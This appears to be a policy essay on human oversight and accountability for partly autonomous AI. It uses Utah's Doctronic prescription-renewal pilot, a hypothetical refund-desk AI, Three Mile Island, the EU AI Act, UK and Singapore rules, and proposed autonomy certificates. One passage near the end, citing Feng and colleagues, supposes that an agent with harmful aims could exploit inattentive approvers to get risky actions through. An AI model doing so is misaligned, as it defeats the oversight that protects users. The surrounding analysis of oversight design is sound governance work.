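Under the signed agreement, phase one covers 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on Politico, instead gave the threshold as the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. That would come to at least 2,250 prescriptions, because the agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. The agreement also requires a review of every decision in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases.

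The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. One phase-one measure is the share of requests the AI approves, which is closer to a measure of convenience than of safety. As written, the agreement bases the move from one phase to the next on the number of patients. The state has since added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, but it gave no figure for this either.

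### The licensing board's objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, they warned, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

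John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, also warned in January that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, raised the risk of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system after its adoption and nobody examines the changes as closely as the original.

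The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI has to perform a full assessment each time, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. Their main reason was that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but it doesn't address the board's objection to later phases, in which no physician will review a prescription before the patient receives it.

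The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also argues for going ahead, in a May 6 memo that compares the pilot with how patients get renewals now. Clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests with limited review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug from the pharmacy's records alone. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed, so delays also do harm. But it concedes that missing information matters most for patients with long-term illnesses, whom the pilot serves.

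### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who agreed with the escalation in 69% of them and found it overly cautious in 31%.

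At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew and 280 escalations. The first physician would agree with about 655 of the recommendations and question the other 65. About 87 of the escalations would be unnecessary.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't say how many cases it included, so the precision of the 91% agreement rate is unclear. If physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, the 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, it would be about 89% to 93%.

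The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, and in 97% of all recommendations at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This figure favours the AI because the second review could turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. If a second physician had also reviewed the recommendations that the first accepted, some of those might have become disagreements.

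The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the licensing board, reports that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a respectable result for a new system, but it doesn't show that the decisions were right, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a recent operation, two physicians reading the same record could both approve the renewal. The state has since started an independent review.

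About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Using a published risk scale, Doctronic itself rated the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed as posing no more than minor-to-moderate risk. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches anyone, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The disagreements are better evidence of how the AI would do alone.

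Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said in October that every renewal in the pilot still required a physician's approval. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signature in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Phase one therefore appears to have taken up nearly all of the first term, so the state has not rushed to the next phase, whatever the agreement's weaknesses.

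### What 250 clean cases would support

Suppose physicians find no serious errors among the first 250 patients, where a serious error is a recommendation that would have badly harmed someone if the prescription had gone out. By the rule of three, the rate of serious error is then below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If the next 1,000 patients also had no serious errors, the bound would be about 0.3% for those patients alone and about 0.24% for all 1,250.

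Whether a serious error rate of 0.24% is good enough depends on the drug and on the alternative. If the system handled 100,000 patients a year, it would make 240 serious errors. Physicians make mistakes with refills too, and if their serious error rate were 0.5%, patients would be safer with the AI. Utah's agreement calls for benchmarking against physicians but gives no error rate for them, so Utah would need to measure that rate under ordinary conditions.

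The larger problem is that the drugs on the list carry very different risks. They include folic acid and the allergy medicine cetirizine, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause fatal ones. With about 190 drugs and 250 patients, physicians would see an average of one or two patients per drug if each patient renewed one. If 5% of patients take anticoagulants such as apixaban, the first 250 would include about 12 such patients, and 12 cases without a serious error can't rule out a serious error rate of 20%. Even after all 1,250 patients with no serious errors, the upper bound on that rate for this group would be nearly 5%.

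Showing a rate below 1% for every drug separately would take about 300 clean patients for each, or 57,000 in total. Requiring 300 for folic acid would be excessive. It would be more practical to group the drugs by how much harm a wrong renewal can do and let each group advance separately. A record of 1,250 clean patients would be a reasonable basis for reducing review of vitamins and allergy tablets, but not of anticoagulants.

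Phase three wouldn't quickly correct a mistaken decision to advance. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious error each month, a monthly review of 10% of renewals would find such an error about once every ten months, and a review of 5% about once every 20 months. The state would probably learn of the problem first from an injured patient or an alert pharmacist.

Utah's newer pilot with Nolla Health matches the evidence to the risk better. Nolla's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review the first 100 patients beforehand and the next 400 weekly afterwards, then at least 10% of prescriptions monthly. If reviewers find no errors, the upper bounds on the error rate would be weaker, at about 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.6% after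 all 500. But the pilot covers only eight topical medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

### How medicine promotes its trainees

In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that hospitals decide separately for each activity when a trainee can work without supervision. He called these activities, such as admitting a patient with a common illness, entrustable professional activities. Supervisors can hand one to a trainee once the trainee has shown the competence to do it.

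On the usual scale, trainees first observe. They then do the activity with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, then with none at hand. Finally, they supervise others. A trainee can be at different levels for different activities, so a surgical resident might close wounds alone but still need a supervisor in the room for an operation.

Utah's phases resemble this scale, and the state's slides mention a "digital residency" as one possible way to license medical AI. The most useful lesson is that each permission covers a specific activity. A hospital wouldn't let a resident manage anticoagulants alone just because they had renewed a few hundred allergy prescriptions correctly.

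The analogy also fails because copies of an AI model share their faults. A doctor who keeps overlooking a particular drug interaction endangers their own patients, but if an AI model overlooks it, every copy will tend to do the same. Suppose 1,000 doctors and one AI system all have an error rate of 0.3%. The doctors' errors are spread over many kinds of case, but the AI's may all fall on patients who take the same two drugs, and a small sample can easily leave those patients out. However, a single correction can fix the fault in every copy, whereas 1,000 doctors have to learn it one by one.

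A supplier can also replace the model overnight, whereas a resident whom a supervisor trusted on Monday is almost the same doctor on Tuesday.

Supervisors also rely on what they know about people in general. A resident who handles complicated cases well can usually handle simple ones, and supervisors can judge whether a resident admits to being unsure. An AI may succeed at a hard task and fail at one that looks easier, so its supervisors have to test more activities separately.

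### What a stage change should specify

The terms of a stage change should specify the evidence required, the cases covered, who decides, what would reverse the change, and what happens when the system changes. The table compares Utah's agreement with a possible rule for letting the refund AI pay some claims without a person reading them.

| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | A possible rule for the refund desk |
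|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Agreement with physicians and other measures, without pass marks | At most 1 error in 475 random cases, graded without the AI's verdict |
| Scope | About 190 drugs, which all advance together | Domestic orders under $50, except gift receipts |
| Who decides | Nobody named for a change of phase | The owner, using figures from someone who doesn't run the AI |
| Return | The state can end the agreement at any time, but no result triggers a return | The clerk reads these claims again if the error chart reaches its limit |
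| Update | The count of patients continues | The permission lapses until the new version passes a test |

The shop should set the pass mark before it looks at the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever figure the AI achieved. It should also grade the kind of cases it wants to release. The AI could have a good record on refunds overall and still do badly on gift receipts, which it gets wrong 10% of the time in the earlier example.

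The person who decides whether a process gets more autonomy shouldn't be the one who saves money when it does. Doctronic employed the physicians who reviewed its AI, and its co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to overly cautious escalations. Utah, by contrast, wrote in its data sheet that it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution. The state's newer pilots improve on the Doctronic agreement on this point. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and two other companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

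Tuning the system can also make its earlier record out of date. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic promises to update the AI regularly and to use clinical outcomes in its training. The system that treats the 1,250th patient may therefore differ considerably from the one that treated the first. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious, the earlier agreement rates no longer apply to the cases it used to escalate. Restarting the count after every small correction would be excessive and could discourage the company from fixing faults. A reasonable compromise is to rerun old cases on the new version, as the refund shop could, and restart the count for any group of drugs in which many decisions changed.

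Reducing a process's autonomy should require less evidence than increasing it. If the shop increased autonomy whenever the measured error rate was below 1% and reduced it whenever the rate was above 1%, a process with a true rate of 1% would move back and forth by chance. The shop should instead require strong evidence to increase autonomy and only a credible warning to reduce it, because an unnecessary reduction adds some hours of work, while a late one lets errors through.

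However, the shop needs staff available to work those hours. Taking back all 9,500 unread requests would again require about two full-time clerks, so a shop that has let those clerks go can't follow its own rule. Taking back only one kind of request is much more practical. The 400 gift-receipt claims, at two minutes each, would take about 13 hours a month.

One useful safeguard in Utah's agreement is that the waiver expires unless the state extends it, so physicians get the decision back if nobody acts. A shop could similarly make each new permission expire after six months, so that somebody has to look at the results before renewing it.

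### Returning drugs to physicians

Utah has already taken some decisions back from Doctronic's AI. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about flecainide, the state's AI office proposed in its May memo to remove it and other drugs of its kind from the list. The later slides for the licensing board list one drug as removed, presumably flecainide, but HealthDay reported in November that the state had dropped two. Patients who need a dropped drug have to get their next prescription from a clinician.

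The memo proposed tighter supervision of other drugs that stayed on the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and other medicines, and would refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would see a physician after about 90 days, a physician would then review the case twice a year, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. The state's slides mention clearer procedures for certain drugs but don't specify whether those procedures include all of these conditions.

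These proposals also weaken the memo's argument that access to patients' full health records would add little safety. That argument rests partly on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the memo later proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

Utah's return to human control was narrow and came before any reported serious harm, whereas Uber went back to two operators in each test car only after the crash in Tempe. But experts' objections prompted Utah's change, rather than a result that the agreement had set in advance as a reason to go back, so the same process might not have worked for a fault that no expert had thought of.

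Going back was also easy then, because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. In phase three, returning a group of drugs to physician review would mean finding physicians for patients who had come to rely on the AI. In its proposal, Doctronic justified the pilot partly by citing a shortage of primary care physicians in all but five of Utah's counties.

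## Who answers for a partly autonomous process

If physicians stop reviewing every renewal in Utah's prescription pilot, someone else will have to answer for a bad renewal. Answering for a process means explaining what went wrong, correcting it and accepting the consequences, which may include paying for any harm.

Responsibility at the refund desk is fairly clear if a clerk reads every draft, since the owner can ask the clerk why a wrong payment went out, or if the AI settles everything, since the owner answers for having allowed it. When the AI settles only some requests, the clerk is still called the refund reviewer but never opens most of the wrong cases. Those cases depend on people whose names customers are unlikely to hear: the owner who chose the $200 limit, the manager who decided which requests go to the clerk, whoever grades the monthly sample, and the supplier's engineers.

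Zheng and colleagues describe how the meaning of a failure changes with the level of autonomy. When people supervise an agent's steps, a failure is an unwanted action that a supervisor might have stopped. When people set only goals and constraints, failures come mostly from the design. At the highest level, a failure reflects on the organisation that delegated its authority. A partly autonomous process can fail in all these ways in the same week, so no single role can answer for all of them.

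AI agents are often compared to employees. At a London conference in September 2026, Kate Jones, who heads the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, said that agents increasingly resemble "an employee operating independently within a defined remit", according to an account on Mondaq. The comparison is a good argument for arranging supervision before deployment. But employers and courts cannot usefully discipline or fine an AI that handles refunds the way they can an employee, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it.

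### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the system and of the people who built and managed it, and it can happen without anybody intending it.

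One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. At 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that removes heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down and started its backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

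The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote that only human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Elish points to people further from the controls. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves and record the tests in ways that saved time and money. Designers had built a control room that gave the operators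 wrong information, and regulators had paid little attention to valve maintenance.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse. The claim is about how much of the blame they deserve, which is hard to establish because Elish offers no method for dividing blame among a dozen people who each did something wrong. A rough test is to ask what the blamed person could see at the time and whether they could have acted on it. The operators do fairly well on this test, since they acted on the readings they had. The managers do badly because they knew about the clogged pipe and had weeks to fix it.

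The same accident also supports an opposite lesson, that people should not have been able to override the automatic system at all. A journalist quoted by Elish said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened. But the relief valve had already jammed by then, and somebody has to deal with equipment that fails in ways its designers didn't expect.

A refund shop could easily create a moral crumple zone by accident. Suppose the owner worries about the 9,500 unread refunds and has the clerk approve them in daily batches of about 317, with half an hour for each batch, or less than six seconds per refund. When a forged receipt gets through, the log shows that the clerk approved it, so the owner can reprimand the clerk and leave the process unchanged.

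### Assigning a duty for each mechanism

The shop can avoid this by naming a person for each mechanism and limiting what that person answers for to what they can control.

| Duty | Who could hold it | What they need | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve cases | The clerk | Time, the evidence, and freedom to refuse | Cases the clerk had a fair chance to judge |
| Set limits | The owner | A full list of what the AI can do | Losses that a sensible limit would have prevented |
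| Grade results | A bookkeeper who doesn't run the AI | Random cases and independent records | Wrong grades and late reports |
| Stop the process | The manager on duty, with a named deputy | The error chart and a control that works | Harm after a clear warning |
| Pay for harm | The shop, which may recover money from the supplier | A contract and records of the cause | Putting the customer right promptly |

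The owner also answers for any duty that nobody holds. Zheng and colleagues similarly say that an organisation shouldn't let an agent operate at a higher level than the accountability it is prepared to accept.

Suppose that on March 12 the AI pays $180 against a forged gift receipt. Depending on the records, this one payment could trace to any of the duties:

- The request was among the 500 that the clerk reviewed, and the clerk approved it without opening the receipt.
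- The AI settled it alone because $180 is under the $200 limit. The owner knew that the AI gets 10% of gift receipts wrong but hadn't excluded them.
- February's sample contained three similar forgeries, and the bookkeeper graded all three payments as correct.
- The error chart reached its limit on March 3, and the manager did nothing for nine days.
- The supplier replaced the model on March 10 without telling the shop, whose contract required notice.

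Several of these may be true at once. If the owner should have excluded gift receipts and the manager should have stopped the process, each can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the loss. The shop therefore has to assign duties beforehand and keep dated records of every approval, change of limit, grade and warning, because without those records the clerk's name will be the easiest to find.

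Paying is a separate duty because a customer shouldn't have to wait while the shop works out who failed. The shop can pay someone the AI wrongly refused and argue with the supplier later. Suppose the contract makes the supplier cover wrongful payments beyond those expected at a 1% error rate. In the month when the update raises the rate to 5%, the AI makes 500 errors instead of 100. If half the errors are wrongful payments of $80 each, the loss is $20,000 instead of $4,000, and the supplier owes $16,000.

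Under that contract, however, the supplier pays nothing for wrongful refusals, so it can save money by making the AI refuse more people. The contract would have to charge for wrongful refusals too.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the main duties between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed, and deployers, which use it. The duties below apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. A shop's refund AI would probably not be classed as high-risk.

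Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state, according to the copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX. None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system can't override, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

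The article does require approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An unofficial edition of *Article 14* adds that this requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of false matches would together catch 84% if their mistakes were independent. But they look at the same two faces, so they will probably share some mistakes and catch fewer than 84%.

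Article 26 covers the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives its text. Deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor how the system operates;
- suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
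- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties fall on the organisation, so the Act doesn't itself penalise the overseer for a failure. This gives the overseer some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, although an employer can still blame an employee internally. A reviewer with six seconds per case arguably has neither the "authority" nor the "support" that the article calls for. But the article sets no minimum catch rate, so an inspector would have to use the working conditions to argue that oversight was inadequate. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short if a harm takes longer to appear, as when a manufacturer rejects a returned item late.

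Article 72 requires providers to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses data, including data from deployers, on how their product performs throughout its life. The article sets no maximum error rate.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed these duties. The sections containing Articles 14 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment's stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives July 24 as the publication date and July 27 as the date the amendment took effect. Article 72, which requires monitoring of high-risk systems, is in a different chapter that was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it can have little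 practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

The amendment also exempts systems placed on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. For AI that suppliers update every few months, whether the rules apply will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change. A company might postpone a useful update to avoid the risk that it does.

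### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, who answers for the driving depends on the driving mode. The Act distinguishes journeys with a "user in charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control, from journeys without one.

While an authorised vehicle drives itself, the user in charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives but keeps other duties, such as insuring the vehicle. If the vehicle issues a transition demand, the user has a set period to take over, after which the immunity ends. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

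When there is no user in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, including detecting and responding to problems. A passenger in the back seat therefore has none of the driver's responsibilities. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act relies on limits and results instead of requiring anyone to approve the vehicle's manoeuvres. An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and must set safety principles that aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average human driver used in Waymo's comparisons. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

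This split protects users from becoming a moral crumple zone better than the EU's oversight duties do, because it sets a point at which the user stops being responsible. Handing control back is difficult, though. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took up to 25.7 seconds to resume control, so a short transition period would make some drivers responsible again before they were driving.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations restrict an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, allocate responsibilities among their own staff and outside suppliers, test and monitor agents, and inform and train users. Under the framework, people approve actions at chosen checkpoints, such as before an irreversible step. It also warns about automation bias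 and recommends checking whether the human oversight works.

| Rule | A person at each decision? | Limits set beforehand? | Measured results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification, with exemptions | Where appropriate, in a recital | No |
| EU, Article 26 | No, but a competent overseer | Use within the provider's instructions | Monitoring, with no pass mark |
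| EU, Article 72 | No | No | Yes, by the provider, with no pass mark |
| UK, user in charge | No, but the user must respond to a transition demand | Authorised places and conditions | Yes, against careful and competent drivers |
| UK, no user in charge | No, but a licensed operator oversees the journey | Authorised places and conditions | Yes, by the same standard |
| Singapore (voluntary) | At significant checkpoints | Yes | Testing and monitoring |

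The UK Act states most clearly who answers in each mode, but responsibility is easier to assign for driving than for hiring, because a vehicle either drives itself or doesn't and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. A hiring system can shape a decision without making it, and people disagree about what a correct decision would be.

### Should the law require human approval?

Defenders of a legal duty to have a person approve each decision have reasons for it besides catching errors. Approvers miss so many errors that the duty may look pointless as a way to catch them.

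One reason to have a person make or review decisions is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. Someone refused a loan or a benefit can ask a human decision-maker for reasons and perhaps change that person's mind. Engin argues that rights to challenge an outcome should grow as an AI gains authority. A second reason is legitimacy, since many people think only a person should deny someone their liberty or livelihood, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Measuring how many errors human reviewers catch can't refute this view. Defenders of human review also want a person to hold responsible, because companies can otherwise blame the software.

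Requiring a person to approve each decision also has practical advantages. It limits how fast the system can act, so a faulty one can't make 10,000 bad decisions overnight. An inspector can also check more easily whether somebody signed than whether an audit used a valid sample.

Opponents reply that a law should prevent harm, and that approval often doesn't. In an example from safety rules for advanced AI, Feng and colleagues say that an agent that needs only a user's quick approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it alone, though a developer might treat the second as more dangerous. They also suggest that an agent with harmful aims could exploit inattentive users to get risky actions approved. And if the information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's intervention could make the result worse.

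The moral crumple zone weakens the argument for having a person to hold responsible. A signature identifies somebody but doesn't show that they controlled the outcome. The UK Act also shows that a legislature can hold a company responsible without requiring a person to approve each action.

Decisions can also be contestable without prior approval. Suppose 50 of the refund AI's monthly errors are wrongful refusals. If clerks reviewed every draft and caught 14% of errors, they would correct 7 of those refusals and spend 333 hours. Suppose instead that the shop tells every refused customer how to appeal, and 30 of the wrongly refused do so, along with 200 whom the AI refused correctly. At 20 minutes each, the 230 appeals would take 77 hours, and clerks who recognised 80% of the wrongful refusals among them would correct 24.

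The appeal works better here because the customer brings new evidence and the clerk has a reason to look for a mistake. But it doesn't help the 20 who never appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrongful payment. People must also know that an AI was involved. Article 26 partly covers this by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. An appeal is no use when the harm is irreversible, as with a fatal dose.

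The right rule depends on what human approval is for. If it is meant to catch errors, the law should require evidence that it does, for example from tests with planted errors, and should allow other methods that catch more. If it is meant to provide legitimacy, the law should require a person to make the decision, with enough time and information to reach a different one from the system's. Merely requiring someone to approve serves neither purpose and gives the organisation someone to blame. Mandatory approval makes most sense for a small number of decisions with severe and irreversible effects. For the rest, limits, audits and appeals are probably a better use of the same labour, provided somebody outside the organisation can check its figures.

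### Fixed categories or continuous positions

Legislators also have to decide how to classify the processes they regulate. The EU AI Act sorts them into risk categories, each with its own duties. Engin argues that systems vary continuously in autonomy, authority and accountability, and that fixed categories hide large differences. For example, diagnostic AI and recruitment AI are both typically high-risk. In Engin's analysis, diagnostic AI usually analyses images with little human involvement but leaves the diagnosis to a physician, while recruitment AI may have more influence over the decision but follows a more restricted process. The same oversight rule will therefore suit one better than the other.

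Categories are also slow to reflect gradual change. A process can drift from 500 human reviews a month to 50 without changing category. Engin proposes that regulators track such changes and intervene before a process reaches a threshold. Under this approach, Article 14 would require different kinds of oversight at different thresholds, and Article 72 would concentrate monitoring on systems close to a threshold.

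The case for categories is that they provide certainty and can be enforced. A company needs to know which duties will apply before it builds a system, and a court needs to be able to decide whether the company broke them. Zheng and colleagues, who write about governance inside ExxonMobil rather than about law, chose five levels for similar reasons. They want different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems, and lawyers and risk staff to be able to use the scale. They also want their definitions to remain usable as technology changes, so they base them on observable behaviour and decision-making authority rather than on particular models.

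Engin's scales lack validated measures, which is a serious problem for a regulator. Suppose extra duties began at 0.65 on an autonomy scale, and one inspector scored the refund desk at 0.62 and another at 0.70. The shop couldn't tell whether it was breaking the law. Setting any such threshold also turns a continuous scale back into categories.

But fixed thresholds give people a reason to stay just below them. If the law required an audit only from 10,000 unread refunds a month, a shop with 9,500 would have a reason to stop growing or to split its refund desk in two. A rule that required shops to grade one in every 50 unread refunds would avoid this. The shop would grade 190 cases at 9,500 refunds and 200 at 10,000, and one extra refund would add at most one case.

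Continuous rules therefore work well for quantities that are easy to count, such as unread cases or money at risk, but badly for something like authority, which inspectors have to judge. Engin herself recommends a combination: categories would set the baseline duties, and regulators would use the finer analysis to write guidance within each category. This seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the guidance should carry, since a company that meets the baseline may argue that it owes nothing more. The delay to the EU's rules also showed that even fixed categories are hard to apply before technical standards exist, and continuous rules would need more standards still.

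### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would state the highest of their five levels of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Developers would store it with the agent's other data so that people and other agents could read it.

A third party would issue the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the testing organisation METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the argument.

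A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate, for example a new tool that can alter a database or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to reapply, though the issuer could handle minor updates faster. At the refund desk, replacing the model or letting the AI issue store credit would require a renewal. It is less clear what should happen when a user changes a setting. If a manager turns off the approval prompts, an agent certified as asking for approval no longer does, even though the developer has changed nothing.

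For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The examiner sets a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If the agent passes, it counts as level 5, the most autonomous. If it fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to pass.

This procedure risks confusing autonomy with ability, which the same paper separates. Suppose the pass mark is 99.5% and the refund AI gets 99% of cases right without ever asking anyone. It fails the first round. If a clerk's approvals then bring it above 99.5%, the examiner rates it at level 4, although nothing in its design makes it wait for a clerk. So an agent that is bad at its job could get a certificate that makes it look closely supervised. Recording how often the agent asks for help, and whether it waits for the answer, would test its design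 better.

A sound certificate would still cover only part of what a customer or regulator needs to know. It could show that an agent stops for approval before consequential actions, but not that the approver reads the request or that the agent's decisions are right. The issuer would also need to be independent, because developers who pay for certificates and choose the issuer may go to the most lenient one. The proposal has no rule for who would pay when a wrong certificate leads to harm.

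Certificates would be most useful for assigning the duties in this process. If the refund AI is certified to ask before paying against a gift receipt, but paid $180 without asking, the developer has to explain why. If the AI asked and the clerk approved the payment in six seconds, the shop has to explain why the clerk didn't have more time.
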